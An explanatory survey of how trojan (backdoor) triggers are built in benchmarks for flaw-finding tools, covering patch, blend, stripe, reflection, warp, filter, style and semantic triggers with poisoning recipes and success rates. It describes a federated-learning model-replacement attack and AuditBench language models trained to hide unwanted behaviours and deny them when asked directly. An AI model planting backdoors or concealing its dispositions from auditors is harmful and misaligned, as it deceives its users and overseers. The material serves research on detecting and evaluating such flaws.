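# Trigger types in trojan benchmarks and how closely they resemble natural model flaws

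## What a planted trigger is, and which natural flaws it might stand in for

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves normally. Security researchers demonstrated trojans in neural networks in 2017. They were concerned that an outside company paid to train a customer's model could hand back one containing a trojan. Researchers who build tools for finding flaws in models later began planting trojans themselves to test whether their tools could find them.

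Such a test is informative only if planted triggers somewhat resemble the flaws that models pick up without an attacker. Whether they do depends on the type of trigger and the natural flaw it is compared to.

### How to plant a trojan

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) uses a network that finds road signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The dataset has 8,612 photographs of American signs. A network trained without tampering got 90.0% of the signs right on average.

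Gu and colleagues used data poisoning, which means corrupting some of the training examples and then training the network as usual. Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of a stop sign, and their target label was "speed limit". They copied stop-sign photographs from the training set, pasted the square onto the sign in each copy, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". The dataset records a box around every sign, which let them scale the square to fit. They then trained the network on the mixture of original and altered photographs, without changing its architecture. Training adjusts a network's weights to fit the labels, and one way to fit these labels while still classifying plain stop signs correctly is to respond to the square. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign networks that were active only when the trigger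 was in the picture.

Two measurements show whether the planting worked. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the planted response. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, write it as a probability, Pr(f(x) = t), where f is the model, t is the target label and x is any input that carries the trigger. An attacker would want it above about 90%. For the yellow square, clean accuracy was 89.3% and the attack success rate was 90.3%. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

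The poisoned network's average accuracy on ordinary photographs is only 0.7 points below the untampered network's, so a customer who tested it would have little reason to send it back. But its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while its accuracy on warning signs rose. Pasting the yellow square sticker onto the test signs also lowered the untampered network's accuracy, from 90.0% to 82.0%. Because the sticker causes some mistakes even without poisoning, a careful tester runs the trigger on an untampered model too. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, adds a third measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that still get their correct label. Robust accuracy and the attack success rate can add up to less than 100%, because a model can also give a label that is neither correct nor the attacker's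 target.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the tester alters or relabels. Chen and colleagues added only about 50 poisoned photographs to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, roughly one in 12,000, and got attack success rates above 90%. Wu and colleagues tried poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% and found that, without a defence, attack success mostly rose with the rate. Against defences that retrain the model on a little clean data, success rose and then fell sharply. They tentatively suggest that a heavily poisoned model fits its clean examples less well, so retraining moves its weights further and removes more of the trojan. In the attack they examined closely, the model fitted 99% of the retraining data at a 5% poisoning rate and 92% at 10%.

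What would the poisoned network make of a warning sign with a yellow square on it? Gu and colleagues report the result for stop signs only. The answer would settle whether the trigger is universal, meaning that it works on any input, or class-conditional, meaning that it works only on inputs of a chosen source class. If stop signs are the only signs that ever carry the square in training, the network may simply learn that a yellow square means "speed limit". To get a class-conditional trigger, the tester also pastes the square onto warning signs and leaves their labels correct, so that the network has to check for the square and for the stop sign together. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describe doing this with a proportion of the images outside the source class. Casper,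 Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, added one such image for every poisoned one. They wanted both sorts of trigger because some real failures come from a single confusing feature and others from an unfamiliar combination. (They call the class-conditional sort "class universal".)

### Why testers plant flaws

Suppose an engineer runs a flaw-finding tool on an ordinary sign classifier and the tool returns two suspicious patterns. The engineer can paste each pattern onto some test photographs and see whether it fools the model. But nobody can tell how many other patterns the tool missed, because no complete list of the model's flaws exists. A test set doesn't help much, because many important failures involve features that the test set does not contain.

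Planting flaws in a model gives evaluators a list of known flaws against which to check a tool's answers. Casper and colleagues put trojans into an image classifier for this reason. They knew each trigger and each planted response, so they could mark a tool's answer right or wrong, and the triggers were still absent from ordinary data, as an unknown bug's cause would be. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that predict patients' death or dependency, although its planted flaws are mostly reversed effects of a symptom or other patient characteristic, not trojans. One flaw reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, which shifted the predictions for 18% of patients by 0.58 in log-odds on average. The language model acting as auditor did not report this flaw in any of three runs, and the miss could be detected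 only because the flaw was already known. In all three runs, it did report a reversal of about the same size involving atrial fibrillation in a different kind of model.

The answer key lists only what the tester planted, but the model also has natural flaws. Reese and colleagues count false alarms as a major problem throughout TrojAI, whose test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. Detectors flagged clean models because those models were bad at some class, or because a patch found by optimisation could fool them, and either flaw can look just like a trojan. The team tried to make its models as accurate and robust as was reasonable, which reduced the confusion but did not end it. Some of the false alarms must have been correct reports of natural flaws that were not in the key.

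### Three kinds of natural flaw

One kind of natural flaw is a vulnerability to optimised input changes. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a printed sticker that, placed on a table, caused an untampered image classifier to report a toaster with 99% confidence. They found the patch by searching for one that would fool an already trained classifier, without touching the training data. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the search as maximising the classifier's average score for the chosen class over many images, patch positions and transformations. This averaging lets a single sticker work in scenes that the search never included. The sticker is visible and reusable, so it is much closer to a trojan trigger than most adversarial examples (inputs altered on purpose to cause a mistake), which are fitted to one image and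 too faint to see.

A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without determining the correct answer. The standard example, also used by Reese and colleagues, is a classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass and comes to rely on the grass. Recent models that take in both images and text have the same weakness. *SpurLens* (2025) lists the accompanying objects that five of these models rely on. For a quill pen, two models relied on a book and three on paper. For a ping-pong ball, one relied on a referee, one on a net, two on a racket and one on the floor, so an engineer could not assume that one model's cues would apply to another, even for the same object.

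In language models, the flaw of most interest is a hidden disposition, a tendency to behave in an unwanted way that ordinary testing does not reveal. One example is sycophantic deference, or giving way to users when they are wrong. Neutral questions would not reveal it, and asking the model about it may not either. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 such behaviours, and trained them not to admit to it when asked directly. Other behaviours include opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. These planted behaviours stand in for natural flaws because it is hard to be as sure that a model has a natural one.

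### Four respects in which a planted flaw may match a natural one

A claim that a trojan is "realistic" could refer to any of four separate things: the form of the trigger, how the flaw got into the model, how strongly the trigger controls the output, and how widely the behaviour spreads beyond the trigger.

Form is the easiest to judge because we can look at the inputs. The yellow square and the toaster sticker each cover a small part of a picture, whereas the grass behind a cow is already in the photograph and fills much of it. A sycophantic model may have no trigger in this sense, unless we count every user with a mistaken opinion as one.

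These flaws arose from training in different ways. The road-sign trojan came from false labels, the reliance on grass came from correct labels on an unbalanced set of photographs, and the toaster sticker exploits weaknesses left by ordinary training. How a flaw arose affects how hard it is to find, even among planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations.

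When a planted behaviour has a trigger, its strength can be measured by how often the trigger works. The yellow square works 90.3% of the time. Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to produce strong associations like this, so finding trojans may be much easier than real debugging. But in their own results, the four triggers that were ordinary objects in unedited photographs worked only 30.8% to 42.8% of the time. Planted behaviour in language models can be weak too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. The behaviour had to appear in more than half of the responses to prompts meant to bring it out, and its rate had to exceed that of an unmodified model by more than 20 percentage points at the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Only seven models passed, so if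 a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find.

Spread, meaning the range of inputs that set off a flaw, is the point of comparison that gets the least attention. Testers often train a trojan to respond to a narrow range. One of the trojans that Chen and colleagues planted in a face-recognition system responded to anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses, but not to a different pair. Some TrojAI triggers worked only in a particular colour or in one part of the image. By contrast, a natural flaw such as a habit of deferring to users could appear in conversations on any subject. Trojans can also spread in ways that nobody trained for. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network trained to recognise American traffic signs and retrained its upper layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The old trigger still cut its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.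 In an unpoisoned network retrained the same way, the trigger cut accuracy from 72.7% to 70.2%.

A match in one of these respects does not imply a match in the others. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for natural backdoors, which are fixed input changes that reliably mislead a model although nobody planted them. In one widely used image classifier, they found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that sent 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single class. The patch closely resembles the yellow square in form and strength, but no poisoning was involved, and they attribute such flaws mainly to the composition of the training data. We also can't tell from this figure whether a slightly different patch would do the same.

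A planted trigger can also have the same form as a natural flaw but teach the network a false association. Casper and colleagues relabelled photographs that happened to contain a fork as "cicada", and they compare the result with the ordinary tendency of image classifiers to associate forks with food. Both associations involve an everyday object in unedited pictures, and networks learn both from labelled photographs. But forks do lie next to food, so the natural association comes from correct labels and often helps the classifier, whereas the planted one comes from false labels.

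## Building triggers from pixels: patches, blends and warps

The yellow square on the stop sign is a signal that somebody adds to a finished image. One equation describes it, along with several later triggers:

x' = (1 − m)x + m·d

Here x is the original image, d is the pattern and x' is the triggered image. The mask m gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1. Tao and colleagues explain that a mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern's pixel. Values in between mix the two. Someone designing such a trigger has to choose a pattern and a mask, then check that the model has learned the intended trigger and not a side effect of it.

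### Patches

A patch trigger has a mask of 1 inside a small region and 0 elsewhere. Before they worked on road signs, Gu and colleagues planted patch triggers in a network that reads handwritten digits from greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels there.

They planted the single-pixel trigger for all 90 pairs of different source and target digits. Across these pairs, the network failed to give the planted answer on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on untouched images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. They did not measure whether people notice the patches.

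The position of the trigger made this easy, because Gu and colleagues had checked that the bottom right corner is dark in every untouched image, so a bright pixel there could only be the trigger. Photographs of road signs have no corner that is always dark. The sticker has to sit on the sign, which can be any size and face any direction. Gu and colleagues could not tilt the sticker to match the sign because the dataset does not record the angle. The three stickers they tried (the yellow square, a bomb and a flower) worked between 90.3% and 94.2% of the time.

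The digit and sign networks also seem to detect their patches differently. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger in the digit networks, but none in the sign networks. (A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides over the image to detect a simple feature.) They think this is partly because the stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build its detector over several layers. A tool that looks for trojans in the first layer might therefore find the digit trojans but miss the sign trojans, although both triggers are patches.

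A pasted square also has a sharp edge, and a network could learn the edge and ignore what is inside it. A tester couldn't detect this from the attack success rate, because every triggered test image has the edge too. The tester would have to paste on a square of another colour and see whether the planted response still appears. Chen and colleagues' test with a different pair of glasses was a check of this kind. They repeated it with their other face-recognition triggers, and a wrong pattern never produced the planted response.

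The success rates above are for particular recipes and do not hold for patches in general. In *Reflection Backdoor*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) tried the BadNets patch on five other image datasets, altering between 0.57% and 3.27% of the training images. The patch worked only 11.40% to 42.86% of the time.

### Blends

A blended trigger uses the same equation, but the mask has one constant value over the whole image. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the usual scale from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright), the pattern has the value 250 there, and the mask is 0.2. The new value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130. Over the whole image, the pattern looks like a faint watermark.

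Chen and colleagues blended two patterns into photographs of faces. One was a cartoon of Hello Kitty and the other was noise, with a random value for every pixel. They generated the noise once and reused it across photographs. They labelled each poisoned photograph as the target person.

The attack uses separate mask values for training and testing, because an attacker wants a faint pattern in the training data, where somebody might inspect it, but can use a stronger one at test time. After training with 115 poisoned photographs containing noise at a mask value of 0.2, the attack success rate was 97.43% on test images with a mask value of 0.5, which gives the noise and the face equal weight. The rate fell to 53.74% when the test mask value was 0.2, and to 1.83% when it was 0.1.

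Training with a fainter pattern helped the model recognise a faint pattern at test time. With 1,154 poisoned photographs and a test mask value of 0.1, the noise pattern worked 44.90% of the time when the training mask value was also 0.1, but only 14.17% when it was 0.2. The model apparently learns something about the pattern's strength as well as its appearance, so a test report that gives only one of the two mask values is incomplete.

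The 115 poisoned photographs make up only about 0.02% of the roughly 600,000 in the dataset, but all of them are labeled with the same person's name. The dataset covers 1,283 people, with an average of about 470 photographs each. If the target person had an average number, about a fifth of the training photographs with that name contained the noise.

Chen and colleagues judged visibility by eye. At a mask value of 0.2, they could clearly see Hello Kitty, but the noise was still hard to notice. However, the cartoon needed less opacity than the noise to work. With 115 poisoned photographs and a mask value of 0.02 in training and 0.2 in testing, it succeeded 83.00% of the time.

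The equation also allows a faint patch, with a mask of 0.2 inside a small region and 0 outside it. Chen and colleagues trained on faint glasses of this kind and tested with solid ones. With 57 poisoned photographs, medium-sized purple sunglasses gave a success rate above 90%, while large black-framed reading glasses gave 7.25%. The reading glasses needed about ten times as many poisoned photographs to pass 90%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they change more of the area around the eyes.

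### Stripes and reflections

Another way to alter the whole image is to add a signal v without removing any of the original image x, which gives x' = x + v. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added faint vertical stripes to road signs. Their signal is a sine wave, v = Δ sin(2πjf/w), where j is the pixel column, w is the image width in pixels, f is the number of waves across the image and Δ is the largest change to any pixel. In training they used Δ = 20 and f = 6 on images 32 pixels wide, which gives six light and six dark bands.

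The trigger for handwritten digits was a ramp, v = jΔ/w, which brightens the image gradually from left to right. This suits digits, whose background is almost uniformly dark. The ramp failed on road signs because a network can hardly detect such a gentle change in a photograph full of texture.

Barni and colleagues wanted poisoned data that would pass inspection, so they altered only images that already belonged to the target class and left their labels correct. Correct labels make the network less likely to learn the trigger, because it can classify a real speed-limit sign correctly while ignoring faint stripes added to the image. If a stop sign with a sticker is labeled "speed limit" instead, the network can fit that label only by using the sticker.

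The attack therefore needs many more altered images. For signs, Barni and colleagues altered 20% of the images in the target class, or about 200 of the 16,000 training images. For digits, they altered 20% to 40% of the target class, and the attack soon stopped working as the share fell below 20%. They also warn that if nearly all the target images had stripes, the network would come to depend on the stripes and make mistakes on ordinary images of that class.

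The success rate on road signs ranged from 26% to 93%, depending on the target sign and the strength of the stripes at test time. These figures overstate how well the trigger works, because Barni and colleagues averaged over only the seven classes that were easiest to attack. Liu and colleagues later tried the stripes on their five datasets and got success rates of 51.89% to 73.26%. Barni and colleagues judged the striped signs by eye and considered the stripes almost invisible.

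Liu and colleagues replaced the stripes with something that a camera often records, the reflection of another scene in a pane of glass. Their formula is x' = x + r ⊗ k. Here r is a second photograph, and k is a kernel, a small grid of weights that blurs, dims or doubles it before the addition. They used three kernels based on the optics of glass:

- When the reflection is as sharply in focus as the main scene, the kernel only dims it, to between 5% and 40% of its brightness.
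- When the reflection is out of focus, the kernel blurs it.
- When the glass is thick enough to reflect twice, the kernel adds two copies, 3 to 8 pixels apart.

They started with 5,000 candidate photographs from a public dataset and searched for the 200 that worked best as reflections. In each round, they trained a trial network on images with 200 of these reflections, counted how often each reflection produced the target label on other images, and used the counts to choose the next 200. The search found effective reflections within nine rounds. They then added these reflections to 20% of the target class, again with correct labels, and got success rates between 75.16% and 91.70%.

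Liu and colleagues tested these networks with reflections from the same selected set, so it is unclear whether the networks respond to any reflection or only to those 200 pictures. A tester could find out by adding reflections that were not in the set. If any reflection works, the trojan will also go off by accident on ordinary photographs taken through a window.

Liu and colleagues used similarity scores to measure how much the reflections alter an image. On one common score, where 1 means identical, images with blurred reflections averaged 0.896 and those with doubled reflections averaged 0.786.

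### Warps

A warp trigger bends the image instead of adding a pattern to it. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) train the network to respond to one particular slight warp. They make it by laying a coarse 4 by 4 grid of points over the image and giving each point a random horizontal and vertical displacement. They then rescale the displacements so that their average size equals a chosen strength, which was 0.5 in the main experiments.

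They then interpolate between the 16 points to get a displacement for every pixel. The interpolation is smooth, so neighbouring pixels move by almost the same amount and a straight line bends without breaking. They also clip any displacement that would point outside the image, because it would otherwise leave a suspicious blank border.

The last step is to resample the image. For each pixel of the new image, the program follows the displacement to a place in the original and reads the value there. That place usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the nearest ones. If the place is 40% of the way from a pixel with value 100 to its right-hand neighbour with value 200, the new pixel gets the value 140. Nguyen and Tran generate the displacements once and apply the same warp to every triggered image.

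Nguyen and Tran's first networks classified warped images as intended, but they found that a few scattered pixels could set off the same response. They concluded that the networks had learned small pixel-level artefacts rather than the warp itself. These artefacts may well come from the averaging step. Here too, a high success rate did not show that the networks had learned the warp, because every triggered image contained both the warp and the artefacts.

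They fixed this by changing the training data. They applied the chosen warp to 10% of the images and gave those the target label, then applied a randomly disturbed version of the warp to another 20% and kept the correct labels. Because the disturbed images are also warped and resampled, the network can no longer predict the target label from resampling traces or from warping in general, only from the chosen warp. On a dataset of everyday objects, the resulting network classified 93.55% of the randomly warped images correctly, compared with 94.15% of the untouched ones.

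The attack success rate was between 98.78% and 99.86% on four datasets. It hardly depended on the particular warp, averaging 99.40% across eight random warps on the everyday objects. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, the network still gave the planted response to 96% of the photographs. The main danger is making the warp too weak, because the warped images then look so much like untouched ones that the network treats their false labels as ordinary labelling errors, and the success rate drops.

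Nguyen and Tran also tested whether people could spot the triggers, including the older ones. For each trigger, they mixed 25 altered road-sign images with the 25 originals, explained to 40 people how the trigger worked, and then asked them which images were genuine.

| Trigger | Altered images that people called genuine | Genuine images that people called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% |
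| Blend | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| Warp | 38.6% | 17.4% |

The warp is clearly the hardest trigger to see, but Nguyen and Tran overstate the result when they conclude that people cannot detect it. Participants caught 61.4% of the warped images, while random guessing would have caught half. They usually noticed a round sign that was not quite round, or a straight edge with a slight curve.

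Stripes and reflections were also much worse at fooling people than their designers' descriptions would suggest. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because Barni and colleagues assumed an inspector who doesn't know what to look for. Trigger strength matters too, and a fainter blend would presumably have fooled more people.

### Triggers computed for each image

Every trigger so far comes from a pattern, a set of pictures or a warp that the tester fixes in advance. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, a few months before WaNet, Nguyen and Tran (2020) made the trigger depend on the image it goes into. They keep the mask equation but use two small neural networks to compute the mask m and the pattern d from the photograph. The mask determines where the trigger goes. They train the mask network first and freeze it, then train the pattern network and the classifier together.

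Each trigger is meant to work only on the image it was computed for. During training, 10% of the images get their own trigger and the target label. Another 10% get a trigger computed for a different image and keep their correct label, so the classifier has to learn to detect whether the trigger matches the image.

The training also penalises the pattern network for giving different images similar patterns. The penalty is ‖x₁ − x₂‖ / ‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖, where x₁ and x₂ are two images, g(x₁) and g(x₂) are their patterns, and the double bars give the size of the difference between them. If two very different images get almost the same pattern, the denominator is close to zero and the penalty is large.

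The attack success rate was between 99.32% and 99.84% on three datasets. With a trigger from the wrong image, the classifier still correctly labeled 96.80% of road signs and 88.16% of everyday objects. It correctly labeled 94.65% of the objects without any trigger, so the wrong trigger lowers accuracy slightly.

Nguyen and Tran then removed parts of the training to see what would go wrong, using the everyday objects:

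- Without the mismatched examples, a trigger computed for one image worked on almost any other, and accuracy on images with the wrong trigger fell to around 10%.
- Without the penalty, the pattern network produced the same pattern for every image. The classifier then had to give both the correct label and the target label to images with the same pattern, and it never got beyond 10% accuracy on anything.
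- Without either, the result was an ordinary patch trojan.

A tester who claims to have planted an input-specific trigger should report accuracy with mismatched triggers, because the attack success rate alone cannot distinguish this design from an ordinary patch. Nguyen and Tran did not test how visible these triggers are to people, and they describe the patterns as unnatural.

### Which triggers could appear in an ordinary photograph

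Patches can appear in ordinary photographs, because people put stickers on signs and wear glasses. But a patch that a tester pastes in digitally is not quite the same as the real object. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends in real sunglasses and reading glasses, from five angles each. To make a trojan respond to the real glasses, they had to train it on real photographs of other people wearing them as well as digitally edited ones. With 20 of each, the sunglasses triggered the trojan in every photograph of two of the friends. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images.

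Reflections also occur naturally, although Liu and colleagues used a search to select their 200. The brightness ramp looks a bit like uneven lighting. The blended noise has no obvious natural counterpart, because camera noise differs from one photograph to the next, while the trigger is the same noise every time.

Nguyen and Tran chose their warp partly because a camera would not produce it. They rejected simpler distortions, such as a tilt or a change of perspective, because moving the camera has the same effect, so an ordinary photograph could be identical to a triggered image. For a similar reason, Gu and colleagues put their bright pixel in a corner that is always dark. An attacker needs a trigger that does not occur by accident, but a tester who wants to imitate a spurious correlation needs a feature that appears regularly in ordinary pictures, as grass does behind cows. Designs borrowed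 from the attack literature are therefore likely to be poor imitations of spurious correlations.

The input-specific trigger is the least like anything a camera could record, since making one requires a neural network trained together with the classifier. It may still resemble another kind of natural flaw, the vulnerability of untampered classifiers to computed patterns. The toaster sticker, for example, was also computed, and it works on a classifier that nobody tampered with.

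## Building triggers from content: filters, styles, objects and scenes

Some triggers depend on how the whole picture looks or on what it shows, so no fixed pattern of pixels describes them. For example, sunset changes nearly every pixel in a photograph of a road sign without changing the sign. A tester can make sunset the trigger by editing photographs to look like sunset or by selecting photographs taken at sunset.

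### Photo filters

A filter trigger recolours the whole image by a fixed rule. Suppose the rule adds 30 to the red and blue values of every pixel and subtracts 20 from the green value. A grey pixel with all three values at 120 becomes 150 red, 100 green and 150 blue, which is slightly purple. The poisoning is otherwise the same as for a patch. Some attacks use Instagram filters. Tao and colleagues illustrate one called Gotham, which gives the picture a grey tone.

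Filters occur naturally, because people post filtered photographs every day, and they also confuse untampered networks. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* reports that nine ordinary classifiers recognised between 16% and 68% of filtered images. The 16% came from a road-sign classifier that got 96.3% of unfiltered signs right. A tester who runs a filter on an untampered network for comparison therefore needs to record how often that network gives the target label, as well as how often it is wrong.

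### Styles learned from examples

Cheng and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a neural network that alters each photograph differently. Their attack, Deep Feature Space Trojan (DFST), makes a photograph look as if it were taken at sunrise.

The network that adds the style comes from a CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate between two sets of images without matched pairs. Matched pairs, such as photographs of the same dog at noon and at sunrise, would be hard to get. The first set was a tenth of each class in the classifier's training data, and the second was 250 photographs from a public weather dataset. Four networks train together. A generator G turns ordinary images into sunrise images, and a generator F does the reverse. For each set, a discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generators learn to produce images that the discriminators accept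 as real.

G could pass by turning every photograph into the same convincing sunrise. To prevent this, the training also requires F(G(x)) to be close to x, so that an image translated to sunrise and back comes out much as it went in. G therefore has to keep the dog in the picture. The training took about five hours on one graphics card, and the trained G serves as the trigger.

After poisoning, the attack success rate was between 97.8% and 99.9% on networks for road signs and small pictures of everyday objects. It was 99.0% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 85.2% and 92.0% on two face-recognition networks. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. Cheng and colleagues made the triggered test images with the same generator, so it is unclear whether a real photograph taken at sunrise would set off the trojan.

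The sunrise style lowers the accuracy of untampered classifiers less than the filters do. The nine untampered classifiers recognised between 55% and 88% of the sunrise images, and eight of them recognised more of these than of the filtered images. The exception was the ImageNet classifier, which recognised 65% of the sunrise images and 68% of the filtered ones.

### Preventing a colour shortcut

Cheng and colleagues found that a simple filter that makes images purplish also produced the planted response, so the poisoned networks had not learned the whole sunrise style. All the sunrise images had this tint, and the networks could fit the false labels using it alone. WaNet's first networks took a similar shortcut. The tint also makes the trojan easy to find, because a scanner can reconstruct a simple colour change.

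The remedy, which Cheng and colleagues call controlled detoxification, runs in rounds:

1. They compare each neuron's activity on ordinary images and on the sunrise versions. A neuron counts as compromised if its activity rises by more than a set multiple of its original value and also by more than a set fraction of the highest value in its layer. The second condition leaves out neurons whose activity was tiny to begin with.
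2. They train a small network, the feature injector, to alter ordinary images so that the compromised neurons respond strongly.
3. They add the altered images to the training data with their correct labels and retrain the classifier.

The injector learns by minimising a cost:

cost = −w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ − w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

Here f₁ is the activity of a compromised neuron, f₂ is the change in the other neurons, and f₃ is a score for how similar the altered image looks to the original. The last term, f₄, is −log p(t), where p(t) is the classifier's probability for the target label t. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each term counts. A low cost means that the injector has found a modest change to the image, such as the purplish tint, that works mainly through the compromised neuron and still produces the planted response.

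Once the classifier has trained on purplish images with correct labels, the tint no longer predicts the target label. But the classifier may pick up another shortcut, so Cheng and colleagues repeat the process until the injector can no longer reach a low loss. In their example, the first two rounds produced mainly colour filters, and the third produced something subtler. The number of compromised neurons fell over the rounds, especially in the early layers, while the attack success rate stayed high.

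The injector's failure shows only that no remaining shortcut is simple enough for this injector, which is slightly simpler than the generator that made the trigger. The classifier may still not have learned "sunrise". Detoxification may also make a trojan less like a natural flaw. Nobody detoxifies an ordinary network, so if sunrises happened to go with one label in its training data, it might well learn only the tint, like the trojan that Cheng and colleagues tried to remove.

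### Two ordinary objects together

A composite trigger consists of two familiar things in one picture. In an example from Tao and colleagues, an airplane in a picture of a car makes the network answer "cat". The training data also contains correctly labelled cars without airplanes and airplanes without cars, so the network has to detect both objects to fit the label "cat". A class-conditional patch also requires the network to check for two things, but with a composite trigger the network already recognises both.

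If the tester makes these pictures by merging two photographs, the network could learn to detect the merging. To prevent this, the tester could also merge pairs of car photographs and label the results "car".

Composite triggers make robust accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose a trojaned network labels a picture a cat when it contains both an airplane and another object. An untampered network might label the same picture an airplane, and it would be odd to count that as a mistake when the picture does contain one. The most similar natural flaw is a failure on an unfamiliar combination of objects, but an untampered network that failed this way would more likely name one of the two objects, or something similar, than a cat.

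### Unedited photographs with false labels

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) define a semantic backdoor as one that produces the attacker's chosen output on unmodified inputs. They took three image triggers from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes: green cars (30 pictures), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of a striped wall (12). To plant the trojan, the attacker changes the label of such a picture, for instance to "bird", but leaves the image unedited.

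Such a trigger can activate without the attacker present. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants self-driving cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. A semantic backdoor would work on unaltered billboards, while adversarial examples would require the attacker to alter hundreds of them.

A dozen pictures would normally have little influence on a network, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked with federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. In each round, the server sends the shared model G to some of the participants, and each participant i trains it further and returns a version Lᵢ. The server then updates the shared model:

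G_new = G + (η/n) Σ(Lᵢ − G)

Here n is the total number of participants and η is a learning rate set by the server. The factor η/n scales down everyone's changes. An attacker who wants the shared model to become X can cancel this scaling by returning G + (n/η)(X − G). The update then gives X plus the honest participants' changes, which are small once the model is mostly trained.

One attacker brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on the planted task in a single round. This figure measures how well an attacker can replace a shared model, and is weak evidence of what 12 relabelled photographs would do in an ordinary training run. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised participants to reach 50% success by replacing the model, compared with 400 by poisoning data alone.

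*Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) reuses the striped-wall trigger but keeps it unique by removing cars in front of striped walls from the other participants' training data and from the ordinary test set. This helps the attack, because correctly labelled examples would teach the network to ignore the wall. But a natural spurious correlation has exceptions, such as cows on a beach, so a tester who wants to imitate one should leave some correctly labelled examples in the data.

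### The natural-feature recipe

The fork that Casper and colleagues tied to the label "cicada" is also a semantic trigger, with an object in place of an attribute such as colour. A natural-feature trigger takes four steps:

1. Run an object detector over existing photographs to find the ones that contain the trigger object.
2. Exclude any object that is already one of the classifier's classes.
3. Change the labels of the chosen photographs to the target label without touching the pixels, and set some of them aside for testing.
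4. Train on the relabelled photographs together with the rest of the dataset.

The second step avoids contradictory labels. If "fork" were a class, the training data would contain some forks labelled "fork" and others labelled "cicada", and this conflict alone might prevent the network from learning the trojan.

It is hard to find an object that appears often enough, and next to enough different things, to serve as a trigger. Earlier researchers staged and photographed such scenes themselves, and one small set of about 3,000 pictures took months. In 2022, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues automated the search in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*. They used ImageNet and Open Images, a collection of about 1.7 million photographs whose object labels people have checked.

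They represent a dataset as a graph. Each kind of object is a point, and a line joins two objects that appear together in enough images, with a minimum of 15 in their first search. A good trigger has strong lines to many other objects. Wenger and colleagues scored the points with four standard measures of centrality. The measure with the most consistent results was betweenness:

cᵢ = Σ σⱼₖ(i) / σⱼₖ

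Here σⱼₖ is the number of shortest paths through the graph between objects j and k, and σⱼₖ(i) is the number of those paths that pass through object i. The sum runs over all pairs of other objects, so an object scores highly if it links many objects that rarely appear together.

The next step is to choose which classes to poison. Suppose the trigger is jeans, and guitars and microphones appear with jeans and with each other. Relabelled pictures of guitarists in jeans would often contain a microphone, and the network might associate the microphone with the target label. Wenger and colleagues therefore look for the largest group of the trigger's neighbours with no lines between them (a maximum independent set). An exact search would take too long on a large graph, so they use an approximate one. For jeans in Open Images, their examples include guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas, high heels and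 horses.

Each usable trigger needed at least five classes to poison, with at least 200 pictures per class without the trigger and at least 50 with it. Triggers such as "man" and "human hand" were excluded because they would set off the trojan by accident too often. The usable triggers included jeans, chain-link fences and doormats in ImageNet, and wheels, jeans and chairs in Open Images.

Most experiments used a network already trained on ImageNet, with its last few layers retrained on ten classes at a poisoning rate of 20%. The results below are averages over the three most central triggers.

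| Training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
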